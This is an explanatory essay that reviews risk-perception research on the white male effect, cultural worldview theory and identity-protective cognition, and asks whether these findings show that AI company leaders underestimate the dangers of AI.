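# Do the worldviews and demographics of AI decision makers bias their risk judgments?

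## Risk perception, worldview and bias: what the question means

A small number of companies decide whether and how to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, but any dangers from those systems fall on everyone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a November 2025 interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He later said that this power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

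AI decision makers are the executives, board members, senior researchers and officials who decide whether and how companies build and release advanced AI. Since the 1990s, researchers polling the American public have found that white men, on average, rate many hazards as less risky than white women and nonwhite people do, a pattern they call the white male effect. People who have higher status, or who favour hierarchy or self-reliance, also tend to rate technological hazards as less risky. Critics argue that AI decision makers come largely from these groups and may therefore underestimate the danger of what they build. That argument applies findings about the general public to a small elite whom the surveys did not sample.

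### Perceiving a risk and accepting it

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how serious a danger is. Risk acceptance is a person's willingness to take a risk, or to impose it on others, given how large they think it is.

Suppose two board members of an AI company are voting on whether to release a new model. Both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and they agree on how many people would die. One votes to release it because it would also speed up medical research. The other votes against because the people who might die have not consented. They have the same risk perception but differ in risk acceptance, so a better estimate of the probability would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

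The distinction matters for people like Amodei, who has told CBS News that Anthropic is thinking about "losing control of the model" and has also said that AI could help cure most cancers. Someone can take a danger seriously and still go ahead. A critic of that choice may be objecting to the acceptance of the risk, and evidence that white men rate hazards low would then do little to support the objection.

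Survey questions can separate risk perception from risk acceptance. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, asked Americans how risky various hazards were, which is a question about perception. They also asked whether society may impose a very small risk on individuals without their consent. The second question fixes the size of the risk, so the answer reveals acceptance.

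### How researchers measure perceived risk

Researchers usually read people a list of hazards and have them rate each one. Flynn and colleagues used 25 hazards, including nuclear power, air travel, cigarette smoking and radon in the home. Respondents chose among four answers, from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk". The researchers coded these answers from 1 to 4 and averaged them into a single hazard index.

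Averaging reduces the effect of oddities, such as one respondent's fear of flying, and shows any general tendency to rate hazards high or low. But the resulting index has no natural unit. Two people who both answer "moderate" may have quite different probabilities in mind, and one of them may be reporting how much the hazard upsets them. Flynn and colleagues asked about the risk to the American public as a whole, which can differ a good deal from the risk to the person answering.

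Researchers studying AI risk often ask people directly for a probability. An extinction estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Probabilities are easier to compare than ratings, and for ordinary events researchers can check them through calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Researchers cannot check extinction estimates this way because there is no record of past outcomes to compare them with. They also have no way to convert between ratings and probabilities, so they cannot tell from a gap of a few tenths of a point on a four-point scale how far apart the same people's extinction estimates would be.

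### Grid, group and the worldview scales

A cultural worldview is a person's preferences about how society should be ordered. Its use in risk research goes back to *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why people guard against certain dangers and neglect others. One of their examples, as retold by a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, was a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern. Another was the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, who believed that a person who ate vegetables and then drank milk would harm the cows. This belief protected the Hima's way of life by keeping them apart from neighbouring farmers, and it meant that no farmer could keep a cow.

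Douglas and Wildavsky thought industrial societies select their dangers in a similar way. In *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, Douglas recalled that the anger against nuclear power had baffled Wildavsky, because the public had shown great confidence in it only two decades earlier. She contributed a scheme that classifies societies along two dimensions. "Group" is how far a group controls its members' lives. It is weak for someone who attends a church once a year and strong for a nun in a convent. "Grid" is how far rules and ranks settle who may do what. Prospect's *Mary Douglas remembered* gives large corporations and families with fixed roles and mealtimes as examples of high grid.

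Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of social order. Strong group and strong grid make a hierarchy. Strong group with weak grid makes an egalitarian enclave, such as a sect. When both are weak, individuals compete and bargain. When grid is strong and group is weak, people live as isolates under rules they did not make. Douglas's examples of isolates include prisoners and the Queen of England.

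The Yale law professor Dan Kahan sets out this scheme's predictions about risk in a later handbook chapter, *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Individualists should dismiss claims of environmental and technological danger because those claims invite restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists should also dismiss them, as an attack on the competence of the people in charge. Egalitarians with strong group ties should find the same claims easy to believe because they already regard industry as a source of injustice.

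The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that some pollution is real, and the objection still applies. Vegetables in a herder's stomach do not generally make cows sick, but most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. Showing that a belief suits someone's way of life does not show whether the belief is true.

In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, turned the theory into a questionnaire, using surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents to build a separate scale for each worldview. Later researchers often found that the items within a scale correlated weakly with one another. Some respondents also scored high on rival scales, and the theory makes no definite prediction for a person who is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

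Kahan and his collaborators therefore used two continuous scales, one from egalitarianism to hierarchy, which represents grid, and one from communitarianism to individualism, which represents group. They first called communitarianism "solidarism", which confused readers. A typical hierarchy item is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." A typical individualism item is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Respondents rate how strongly they agree with each item. The researchers reverse the scores of items worded the opposite way, then average the scores on each scale to place each respondent on a two-dimensional map. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) reported reliabilities of .81 for the hierarchy scale and .77 for the individualism scale in a 2004 telephone survey, using a measure of internal consistency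 where 1 is perfect.

The scales are strongly American, as Douglas told Kahan's group, and Kahan suspects they would work poorly if simply translated. Several hierarchy items are directly about race and sex, such as one on whether the women's rights movement has gone too far. That wording may explain some of the overlap between scoring high on hierarchy and being a white man.

Cultural theorists also disagree about whether a worldview belongs to a person or to an institution. Kahan treats it as a fairly stable personal trait. Steve Rayner held that people take on an institution's outlook only while they have a role there. Kahan doubts this, but knew of no one who had run the decisive test of moving people at random between institutions to see whether their perceptions of risk changed. If Rayner is right, replacing an AI company's executives would do little to change its risk judgments, because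 their successors would acquire the same outlook in the job.

### How to read a regression result

White men in a survey may also be richer or more conservative than the other respondents, and any of these traits might account for their ratings. Regression is a statistical method that estimates how much ratings differ, on average, between people who differ in one trait but are alike in the others that the researchers measured. If sex predicts a rating "after controlling for" income and politics, men and women with similar incomes and politics still give different ratings on average. "Predicts" means that knowing a person's sex improves a guess about their rating, whether or not sex causes the difference.

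How much the guesses improve is the "variance explained", written R². Someone who knew nothing about the respondents would do best to guess the average rating for each of them, and would make errors of a certain size. Guesses that use the measured traits make smaller errors, and R² is the proportional reduction:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the traits) ÷ (sum of squared errors using only the average)

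A value of 0 means that the traits do not help, and 1 means that they predict every rating exactly.

Kahan and colleagues supply a worked case. They asked 1,844 American adults about pollution, global warming and nuclear power, averaged the answers into a score for environmental concern, and ran the regression with and without the worldview scales. Some of the results were:

| Predictor of environmental concern | Without worldviews | With worldviews |
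|---|---|---|
| Being female | .14 | .11 |
| Being Black | .05 | .02 (not significant) |
| Conservative ideology | −.19 | −.06 (not significant) |
| Hierarchy | | −.27 |
| Individualism | | −.09 |
| Variance explained (adjusted R²) | .21 | .27 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that readers can compare predictors with different units. A minus sign means less concern. "Not significant" means that chance alone could plausibly produce a coefficient of that size. In the original units, the .14 for sex is a difference of about 0.18 points between men and women who are otherwise alike. That difference falls to about 0.14 points once the calculation includes worldviews, and the coefficient for race falls to almost zero.

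Kahan and colleagues wrote that the worldview scales raised explanatory power by "nearly 30%". That is correct as a relative increase, but the share of variation explained rose only six percentage points, from 21% to 27%, leaving 73% unexplained even with every trait in the model. Nobody could predict a particular executive's view of a hazard from these results. A single survey also can't show whether people's values shape their sense of danger or their experience of danger shapes their values.

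A coefficient that vanishes under controls is also easy to misread, because the groups may still differ. If Black Americans worry more about pollution because they are more egalitarian, controlling for egalitarianism explains the gap between Black and white respondents, but the gap still exists. A committee with no Black members would still, on average, worry less about pollution than one that included them. The controlled figure helps explain why the groups differ, but estimating how a committee's membership affects its level of worry requires the raw figure.

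### Three meanings of bias

In its weakest sense, bias is a difference between groups' judgments. White men rate the risk of nuclear power lower than other people do, but this comparison alone cannot show whether white men underestimate the danger, everyone else overestimates it, or both are wrong.

Bias can also mean systematic error, where judgments are repeatedly wrong in the same direction. Showing this requires a standard independent of the disputed opinions, such as accident records or forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Such a standard is hard to find for advanced AI.

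"Bias" can also mean holding values that are unrepresentative of the people who bear the consequences. Decision makers could get every probability right and still weigh medical progress against the chance of catastrophe in a way that most people would reject. Kahan and colleagues drew this distinction between factual errors and values for environmental law. Without taking a side, they wrote that one might argue the law should disregard white men's low risk ratings because the ratings are mistaken, or because they express hierarchical and individualistic norms that the law ought not to endorse.

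The remedy for bias depends on whether "bias" means an error or a disagreement about values. Better evidence may correct an error, but it may not settle a disagreement about values, where the natural remedy is to give other people a say.

### Four positions

Flynn and colleagues suggested in 1994 that white men may see less risk than other people because they create, manage, control and benefit from so much of it. On this view, security and status make people perceive less danger. Kahan and colleagues attribute the gap to cultural worldview. They hold that people credit or dismiss evidence of danger to protect the standing of their own group, a process known as identity-protective cognition. Sceptics reply that the gap, known as the white male effect, is small, varies from place to place, and cannot support the conclusions that critics of the AI industry draw from it. A fourth position sets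 demographics aside and holds that a futurist worldview, with its hopes for a vast and technologically transformed future, distorts how its adherents judge the risks of AI.

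## The case that security and status lower perceived risk

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may rate risks lower because of their position in society. For example, someone who manages a chemical plant draws a salary from it, has a say in how it runs and can usually afford to live upwind. Someone who lives beside the fence breathes the fumes, has almost no say and may have good reason to distrust the managers. If position affects perceived risk in this way, white men should on average see less risk than women and nonwhite men, who on average have less power over hazardous technologies and benefit less from them. The researchers qualified this explanation with "perhaps" and wrote that their survey could not fully test it.

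### The 1994 study

Between November 1992 and January 1993, interviewers telephoned a random sample of English-speaking Americans and completed 1,512 interviews, a response rate of 50.7%. The respondents were 616 white men, 659 white women, 97 nonwhite men, 117 nonwhite women and 23 people who did not state their race.

White men gave the lowest ratings of the four groups. Their ratings differed significantly from those of white women and nonwhite women on all 25 hazards, and from those of nonwhite men on 20. Still, more than half of white men rated cigarette smoking a high risk, and 23% gave nuclear power plants the same rating. The differences were also modest. On the four-point scale, men of all races averaged 2.9 across the 25 hazards and women averaged 3.1.

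Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. Flynn and colleagues used this similarity to argue against earlier proposals that women worry more for biological reasons, because they give birth or are physically more vulnerable to violence. If that were so, nonwhite women should also worry more than nonwhite men. Another common explanation, that women know less about technology, does not account for their higher ratings of alcohol and AIDS. Women who work as physical scientists also rate nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues do.

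The argument against biology depends on only 214 nonwhite respondents. A gap between the sexes had to be about two and a half times as large among them as among white respondents to count as significant, assuming that both groups' answers were similarly spread. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) surveyed 520 nonwhite respondents. The women gave 10 of 19 hazards significantly higher risk ratings than the men did, although only 2 of those differences remained significant under a stricter statistical test. Nonwhite American men and women therefore probably differ somewhat too, and biology or upbringing could still explain part of the difference.

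Flynn and colleagues also checked whether other traits explained white men's low ratings. They controlled for income, education, political orientation, age, having children at home, perceived control over health risks and how important people thought technology was. Being a white man still predicted low ratings almost as strongly as before. They concluded that these traits do not account for the gap and that power, trust and alienation might.

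That result is harder to reconcile with the status explanation than it may seem. Income, education and a sense of control over one's health are all part of security and status, so if status produces the gap, controlling for them should shrink it noticeably. A defender can reasonably answer that a survey question about income misses much of what status involves, such as whether people in authority take you seriously. But that answer means the 1994 regression didn't test the explanation.

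The pattern across hazards is also mixed. White men's answers differed most from everyone else's on nuclear power and nuclear waste, which fits the explanation, but also on suntanning, stress and alcohol. Suntanning is a personal habit, which no one manages for the public or imposes on poor neighbourhoods. White men might feel more in control of their own habits, or they might be less inclined to rate any hazard as a high risk.

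### The 246 men who saw the least risk

Only some white men gave low ratings. To find out which of them produced the gap, Flynn and colleagues ranked the white men by their average rating and removed them one at a time, starting from the lowest. They stopped when the remaining white men had the same average as all the women and nonwhite men, which took 246 removals and left 370 men.

The remaining white men match everyone else on average because the lowest scorers were removed. The match therefore doesn't show that the removed men are a separate class, or that the other white men see risk just as everyone else does. Suppose four men score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and everyone else averages 3. The men average 2.5. Without the man who scored 1, the other three average 3, even though the four scores were evenly spaced and he belonged to no distinct type. The same procedure would produce a match for almost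 any group with a lower average than its comparison group.

The size of the subgroup is also uncertain. In the June 1994 manuscript, it is 246 of 616 white men, or 40%. Later papers often give a lower figure. For example, the abstract of *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) attributes the race and gender differences in the earlier study mainly to 30% of white men. That would be about 185 men, but the manuscript describes no group of that size and the abstract does not explain the figure, so 40% is the better figure for the procedure described above. When Satterfield and colleagues applied the same procedure to their own survey, they had to remove 48% of the white men. The share depends on how far apart the averages are and how widely the scores spread, so there is no reason to expect a fixed percentage of white men to see little risk.

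In the manuscript, 101 white women, 16 nonwhite men and 7 nonwhite women scored below the highest-scoring of the 246 men. So 40% of white men fell in this low range, compared with 15% of white women, about one in six nonwhite men and 6% of nonwhite women. White men were much more likely to see this little risk, but a third of the people who did were not white men.

Flynn and colleagues then compared the attitudes of the 246 men with those of the other 1,243 respondents:

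| Attitude | 246 low-rating white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts government and industry to manage the risks of technology | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Trusts the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Accepts that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| Opposes letting local residents close a nuclear plant they think is badly run | 50.4% | 25.1% |
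| Opposes public votes on issues such as nuclear power | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| Denies having very little control over risks to their health | 73.6% | 63.1% |

The 246 men were also better educated, richer and more conservative than the others. About 43% had a college or postgraduate degree, compared with 26% of the others, and 32% had household incomes above $50,000, compared with 21%. They fit the status explanation, which describes people who are comfortable, trust those in charge and are reluctant to give neighbours a veto.

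Even so, only a minority of these men accepted that society may impose a small risk on people without their consent. That question measures risk acceptance, and the gap of 11 percentage points between the men and other people shows that they differed in what they would permit as well as in what they feared. The men were also more likely to agree that the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. Kahan and colleagues later used that statement to measure hierarchical values, and this result fits their worldview explanation at least as well as one based on security and status.

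The comparison is also weak because the researchers chose the 246 men for seeing little risk, then compared them with people who mostly saw more. People of any race or sex who think nuclear power is safe will tend to trust the engineers who run it. Testing whether these attitudes are peculiar to white men would require comparing the 246 with the 124 women and nonwhite men who gave similarly low ratings, and the manuscript does not report that comparison.

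### Measuring vulnerability and injustice directly

In 1997 and 1998 the same research group ran a second national telephone survey, with extra interviews in heavily Black, Hispanic and Asian areas. White men again gave the lowest risk ratings overall among the 1,204 people interviewed, but the pattern was less consistent than in the 1994 results. Asian men rated six hazards lower than white men did, according to the archive record for the data, Slovic (2013), *Sociopolitical Determinants of Perceived Risk, 1998*. Ratings also varied a good deal among the Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents, whom the earlier study had combined into one group.

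Finucane and colleagues, who used this survey, concluded that the distinction between white men and others was more complex than researchers had thought. One complication is trust, because the 1994 survey had asked about government and industry in a single question. In the new data, white men trusted the managers of technology more than other people did, but trusted government less. Satterfield and colleagues summarise this finding as a preference among white men for controlling risks themselves. Confidence in their own control might therefore explain both results, which general confidence in authority cannot.

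Satterfield and colleagues used the same survey to test the status explanation more directly. They built an index of social vulnerability from six questions. Respondents said whether they often felt discriminated against, whether their world seemed to be falling apart, whether people like them were missing out on economic growth, and whether they had little control over risks to their health. They also rated their health and medical care. Satterfield and colleagues built a second index, of perceived environmental injustice, from four statements about pollution in minority communities, such as the claim that these communities lack the political clout to keep hazardous facilities away.

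The researchers then predicted people's average rating of 19 hazards, first from race and gender alone and then with the two indices added. The coefficients are again in standard deviations, with a minus sign for lower perceived risk:

| Predictor | Race and gender only | With both indices |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | .28 | .24 |
| Being white | −.22 | −.10 |
| Social vulnerability | | .27 |
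| Perceived environmental injustice | | .18 |
| Variance explained (R²) | .13 | .23 |

Vulnerability and injustice accounted for more than half of the racial gap but only about a seventh of the gender gap. About half of the nonwhite respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and 21% of white women. On the four-point vulnerability index, white men averaged 1.96, white women 2.05, nonwhite men 2.24 and nonwhite women 2.30. White women felt nearly as secure as white men, so a lack of security cannot explain much of why they saw more risk.

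This is a serious limit on the status explanation, because the difference between white men and white women is a large part of the white male effect. Satterfield and colleagues acknowledged that gender was "still relatively unexplained" and thought that better measures of vulnerability might help explain it. They noted, for instance, that a woman who reads "violent crime" in a questionnaire may think mainly of rape, while a man may think of a physical attack, but their own index included no measure of such differences.

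The explanation better accounts for differences among white men. Those who saw the least risk averaged 1.84 on vulnerability, while other white men averaged 2.08, close to the 2.13 average for everyone else. Among people who scored in the top third on both vulnerability and injustice, the usual gap in risk ratings between white men and everyone else largely disappeared. But that group included only 34 white men, and the researchers called the result suggestive.

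It is also unclear what causes what. People may say they have little control over their health because they believe the air and water are full of poisons. The statements about pollution in minority neighbourhoods are partly about hazards, so people who agree with them would be expected to rate hazards higher. When Satterfield and colleagues added further traits to the analysis, better-educated people saw less risk (−.18), but income had practically no predictive power (−.01). Money is the most obvious form of security, so the income result gives little support to the idea that wealth itself makes people unafraid, although the vulnerability index may already have captured income's effect.

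### Local tests beside the chemical plants

Differences in national survey answers may also reflect differences in people's surroundings. In the 1994 study, 45% of white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of nonwhite respondents. If nonwhite Americans live closer to pollution, their greater concern may accurately reflect greater exposure, and white men may be right that their own streets are clean. The hazard questions were about the American public as a whole, but people may well judge the country by their own neighbourhood.

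Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, surveyed residents of "Cancer Alley", the industrial stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, where pollution is hard to ignore. Women saw environmental risks as more serious than men did, and Black residents saw them as more serious than white residents did. Most of the difference came from white men, who perceived the least risk, and Black women, who perceived the most. Both groups still differed from the others after Marshall controlled for other variables. Marshall, Picou and Formichella (2003), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, surveyed coastal counties around Mobile Bay and the Gulf of Mexico, where health authorities had warned people about mercury in fish. White men there were also more accepting of environmental risks than other groups.

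The gap therefore does not depend on white men living far from industry. But a region more than a hundred kilometres long contains both streets next to refineries and comfortable suburbs, so its residents may still have quite different exposures. *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk* (Chakraborty, Collins and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem by matching the addresses of 586 households in Greater Houston with government estimates of the extra cancer risk from industrial and traffic pollution at each location. People exposed to more industrial cancer risk were more worried about air pollution. Black residents were also significantly more worried in an analysis that included these exposure estimates. Exposure therefore seems to explain some of people's concern, but not all of the racial difference.

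A much smaller study, *Not black and white*, found no white male effect. Garett Sansom and colleagues at Texas A&M University surveyed 150 residents of Manchester, a compact neighbourhood by the Houston Ship Channel where everyone faces much the same pollution. Most residents, whatever their race or sex, thought that living near pollution sources was a health risk. Only about 42 respondents (28%) were white, men and women combined, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

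Supporters of the status explanation can explain both outcomes. White men in Cancer Alley may own, manage or work in the plants, which would keep their perceived risk low. White men in Manchester share their neighbours' exposure and perhaps their lack of influence, which would raise it. This flexibility is a weakness. None of these studies separated status from being a white man, which a proper test would do, for example by comparing white male plant managers with unemployed white men on the same polluted street.

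### What the explanation predicts about AI decision makers

Flynn and colleagues thought that having control over a technology and benefiting from it lower perceived risk, and AI decision makers have an unusual amount of both. These decision makers create the technology, control its release and in many cases own shares that rise with its success. If the status explanation is right, they should rate the dangers of AI lower than people who have no such control and receive fewer of the benefits. This is an extrapolation, because the surveys covered hazards such as radon, pesticides and nuclear waste.

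On this account, perceived risk depends on a person's position, and race and sex are only rough signs of that position. A woman who runs an AI company should see less danger in its models than a white male illustrator who has lost his income to them. Appointing more women and nonwhite people to the same jobs, with the same powers and shareholdings, should then change risk judgments less than the survey averages might suggest.

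The explanation should also work better for some dangers than for others. Wealth and influence can protect an executive from a biased hiring system or a lost job, but they offer no obvious protection from human extinction. Executives might still give a low estimate of extinction risk because they feel in control of their own systems, but not because they expect the harm to fall on somebody else. If so, the gap in perceived risk between AI decision makers and the public should be widest for harms that fall mainly on people with little power.

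Control can also make people complacent. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* cites the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. A bipartisan commission concluded that complacency among executives, engineers and the responsible government officials had been a major cause. These people knew the technology well and dealt with its hazards routinely. Similarly, staff at an AI company that has released many models without a catastrophe might come to expect the next release to go the same way.

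Flynn and colleagues doubted that showing people statistics and risk assessments would make them see the world as white men do. They thought the disagreement came from who had power and who bore the burdens, and they called for a fairer society and fairer ways of managing risk. Applied to AI, their argument would favour giving the people exposed to a system some authority over its release, such as a right to delay it, rather than sending its developers another report on the dangers. The white men in their survey who rated risks low were twice as likely as everyone else to oppose giving a nuclear plant's neighbours that kind of power.

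## The case that cultural worldview explains the gap

Kahan and his collaborators, two of whom had worked on the 1994 survey, proposed that white men who see little risk are defending their standing against a threat. If society accepted that industry or guns were dangerous, men who earn respect through them would lose some of that respect, so they have a reason to doubt the danger. The status explanation, by contrast, describes these men as too secure to feel much danger.

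Kahan and colleagues called this process "cultural status anxiety" in their 2005 draft. In the published article, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007), they renamed it "identity-protective cognition" and drew more on psychological research into how belonging to a group affects what people believe.

### From a group's standing to a belief about danger

Suppose a man runs a timber company in a town that admires people who build businesses and take charge. Scientists report that chemicals from the timber industry are poisoning the river. If the town believes them, the government may restrict the industry, and running a timber company may become shameful. The owner could lose respect as well as profit, so he has two motives to doubt the report. His friends who share his outlook have the first motive even if they own no timber.

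By contrast, a neighbour who sees big business as a source of inequality has a motive to believe the report before checking the chemistry, because to her it confirms that the people in charge do not deserve their rank.

The 2005 draft lists several ways such a motive could produce a sincere belief. People may have a bad feeling about activities they disapprove of, look for flaws only in studies they dislike, recall the accidents that fit their expectations, or trust experts who seem to share their values. The survey did not test which of these was at work. Kahan does not attribute the disagreement to careless thinking. In a post for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, he wrote that people who reason analytically are even more polarised on issues such as climate change than people who rely on intuition.

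The same mechanism can produce differences between the sexes and races. Hierarchical norms assign men to business and government and women to the home, so an attack on industry threatens hierarchical men more than hierarchical women. Individualists admire success in the market whoever achieves it, so individualist men and women should dismiss the attack about equally. Egalitarians have no such status to protect, so Kahan and colleagues predicted that egalitarian men and women of both races would be concerned.

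### Environmental risk in the 2004 survey

To test these predictions, Kahan and colleagues used their 2004 telephone survey of 1,844 American adults. They had recruited extra Black respondents, and the sample included 519 white men, 707 white women, 153 Black men and 254 Black women. They split the respondents at the median score on each worldview scale, which gave four groups. The table shows each group's average concern about environmental risks, with higher scores meaning more concern. The percentages show how the members of each race and sex were spread across the four worldviews.

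| Worldview | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 (49%) | 2.90 (31%) | 3.21 (8%) | 3.31 (11%) |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.80 (19%) | 3.07 (22%) | 3.33 (14%) | 3.27 (18%) |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 (13%) | 3.28 (18%) | 3.25 (19%) | 3.30 (22%) |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 3.23 (20%) | 3.35 (29%) | 3.38 (58%) | 3.34 (50%) |

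Among hierarchical individualists, white men scored 0.60 points lower than Black men. Among egalitarian communitarians, the gap was 0.15 points and not statistically significant. White men's scores varied far more with worldview than Black respondents' scores did. Egalitarian communitarian white men scored 0.62 points higher than hierarchical individualist white men, while the four averages for Black women were all within 0.07 points.

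The 0.60 figure is uncertain because only 8% of the 153 Black men, about 12 people, were hierarchical individualists. With so few, the true average for such men could easily be 0.3 points higher or lower.

The table can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the racial gap comes from white and Black men holding different worldviews. White men averaged 2.83 overall and Black men 3.33. If white men had kept their own average within each worldview but held the four worldviews in the same proportions as Black men, their overall average would have risen to about 3.09, closing roughly half of the gap. The other half remains because white men were less concerned than Black men with the same worldview. Giving white men the same mix of worldviews as white women, who averaged 3.13, would close less than a third of the gap between the sexes. Kahan and colleagues therefore need the second part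 of their theory, that the same worldview affects different people differently, at least as much as the first.

### What the regressions add

Adding the worldview scales raised the variation explained in environmental concern from 21% to 27%. The effect of race disappeared, but most of it was already gone before the scales were added. White and Black respondents differed by about 0.3 points before any controls. Controlling for party, ideology and the other traits in the first regression reduced the difference to about 0.07 points, and adding the worldview scales reduced it to about 0.03. Kahan could reply that people choose their party partly because of their worldview, so some of the earlier reduction is also due to worldview. The regressions can't show how much.

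Sex still predicted concern after the researchers added the worldview scales. They then added an interaction, which lets the effect of one trait depend on another. In simplified form, the equation is:

concern = a + b × female + c × hierarchy + d × (female × hierarchy)

"Female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. Each extra point of hierarchy changes concern by c for men and by c + d for women. The difference in concern between a woman and a man with the same hierarchy score is b + d × hierarchy, so it can be small among egalitarians and large among hierarchists. Kahan and colleagues found this pattern, with concern falling faster among men than among women as hierarchy rose.

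In this regression the coefficient for being female changed from .11 to −.39. The new figure is the predicted difference between a woman and a man who both score zero on the worldview scales, which start at 1, so it does not show that women were less worried than men. The interaction also barely improved the predictions, with the share of variation explained remaining at 27%.

In a final regression, Kahan and colleagues replaced the worldview scales with a marker for white men in the hierarchical half of the sample. Neither sex nor race then predicted concern. They concluded that these men accounted for all of the sex and race differences. This test is fairer than the 1994 study's because the researchers selected the men by their values rather than by their low risk ratings.

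But most of the white men in the sample (68%) were hierarchical. The regression also compared women of every worldview with the remaining men, most of them egalitarians. Comparing egalitarian women with egalitarian men is a harder test. Among egalitarian individualists, white women scored 3.28 and white men 3.10, a statistically significant difference. Kahan later wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project that there was no white male effect on environmental risk outside the hierarchical individualists, whose white men make up less than a sixth of the population. The 2005 averages do not fit that summary, because white men also scored well below white women among hierarchical communitarians (2.80 versus 3.07).

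All the figures above come from the draft, and Kahan and colleagues describe the 2007 article as a substantially revised version of it. The article concludes as strongly as the draft did that sex and race influenced perceived risk only in combination with particular worldviews. The averages support the more modest claim that worldview accounts for much of the white male effect and that the effect is largest among people with hierarchical values.

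### Guns, abortion and business taxes

Identity-protective cognition implies that white men will fear some hazards more than other people do, and that other groups will underestimate certain risks too. If white men just had a higher tolerance for danger, they would rate every hazard low. Kahan and colleagues chose guns and abortion to test these predictions.

Hunting, protecting a family and owning a gun earn men respect in hierarchical and individualist communities. White men who held both hierarchical and individualist values gave guns the lowest danger rating of any group, 2.05, on a scale where higher scores mean more danger. White men who were egalitarian communitarians rated guns a point higher, at 3.05, which was also above the ratings from Black men (2.73) and Black women (2.80) with the same worldview. A theory based only on white men's security or temperament has trouble explaining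 why these white men were so fearful.

Worldview also predicted more for guns than for the environment, raising the variation explained from 27% to 40%. Some of this may be because the gun scale included two items about gun control itself, so it partly measured which policies people wanted. The scale also asked about the danger of being unable to defend oneself, so the researchers did not assume that people who saw guns as safe had no fears. Hierarchists and individualists worried more about being disarmed, while egalitarians and communitarians worried more about being shot.

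The pattern for hierarchy reversed on abortion. Respondents said whether they agreed that women who get abortions "are putting their health in danger". Drawing on the sociologist Kristin Luker, Kahan and colleagues argued that legal abortion threatens the standing of women who have devoted themselves to motherhood, so they predicted that hierarchical women would see the most danger. The prediction held among white respondents. Hierarchical communitarian women scored 3.03, hierarchical communitarian men 2.77, and egalitarian individualist women 2.31.

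The statistician Andrew Gelman worried that such answers might measure politics as much as perceived risk, since an opponent of abortion could agree with the statement without having a view on medical complications. The hierarchy scale has a related problem. It predicted answers about abortion largely because of four items on traditional gender roles, and it is not very surprising that people who want women in traditional roles also speak badly of abortion.

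Black respondents were an exception to the theory. They saw more danger in abortion than white respondents did, even after the researchers controlled for worldview. Kahan and colleagues reexamined the data and found that egalitarian Black respondents held more traditional views of gender than egalitarian respondents generally. They suggested that some Black Americans affirm conventional family norms to counter racist stereotypes, but called this conjectural. The explanation may be true, but the theory did not predict it. If researchers can find a threatened identity to explain any result after seeing it, the theory's fit with the results is weak evidence for the theory.

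Kahan ran a cleaner test in September 2012, asking a national sample of 800 people about climate change and about the risk that high business taxes pose to "human health, safety, or prosperity". White men worried less than others about climate change but more about business taxes, and hierarchical individualist white men accounted for both differences (Cultural Cognition Project, 2012). This result is evidence against the idea that white men are generally less fearful, although calling a tax rate a risk to prosperity comes close to stating an economic opinion.

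### The conservative white male effect

Political ideology is another way to measure the values that Kahan's scales are meant to capture. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap first found that conservative white men in the United States differed from other adults in their views on climate change. Their second study used nine Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 to examine worry about a wider range of environmental problems. Conservative white men worried significantly less than other adults, even after the researchers controlled for the separate effects of being conservative, white and male.

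McCright and Dunlap also tested whether the ordinary white male effect remained after they controlled for ideology. Being a white man no longer had a significant effect on their index of environmental worry, and its effect on answers to a single question about the quality of the environment was borderline significant.

McCright and Dunlap also found that conservative white men worried about as much as other adults did over a range of problems unrelated to the environment. They concluded that the effect applies mainly to dangers that call for government regulation. This supports Kahan's account over any theory that white men worry less in general.

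They also offered a second mechanism, system justification, a tendency to defend existing social arrangements because they exist. Kahan praised the study but thought the two mechanisms might be rivals and wanted someone to test them against each other. The two would have different effects where the established rules hurt a group's standing. In a country with long-standing, strict limits on industry, system justification should lead conservative businessmen to defend the limits, while identity protection should lead them to doubt the dangers the limits address.

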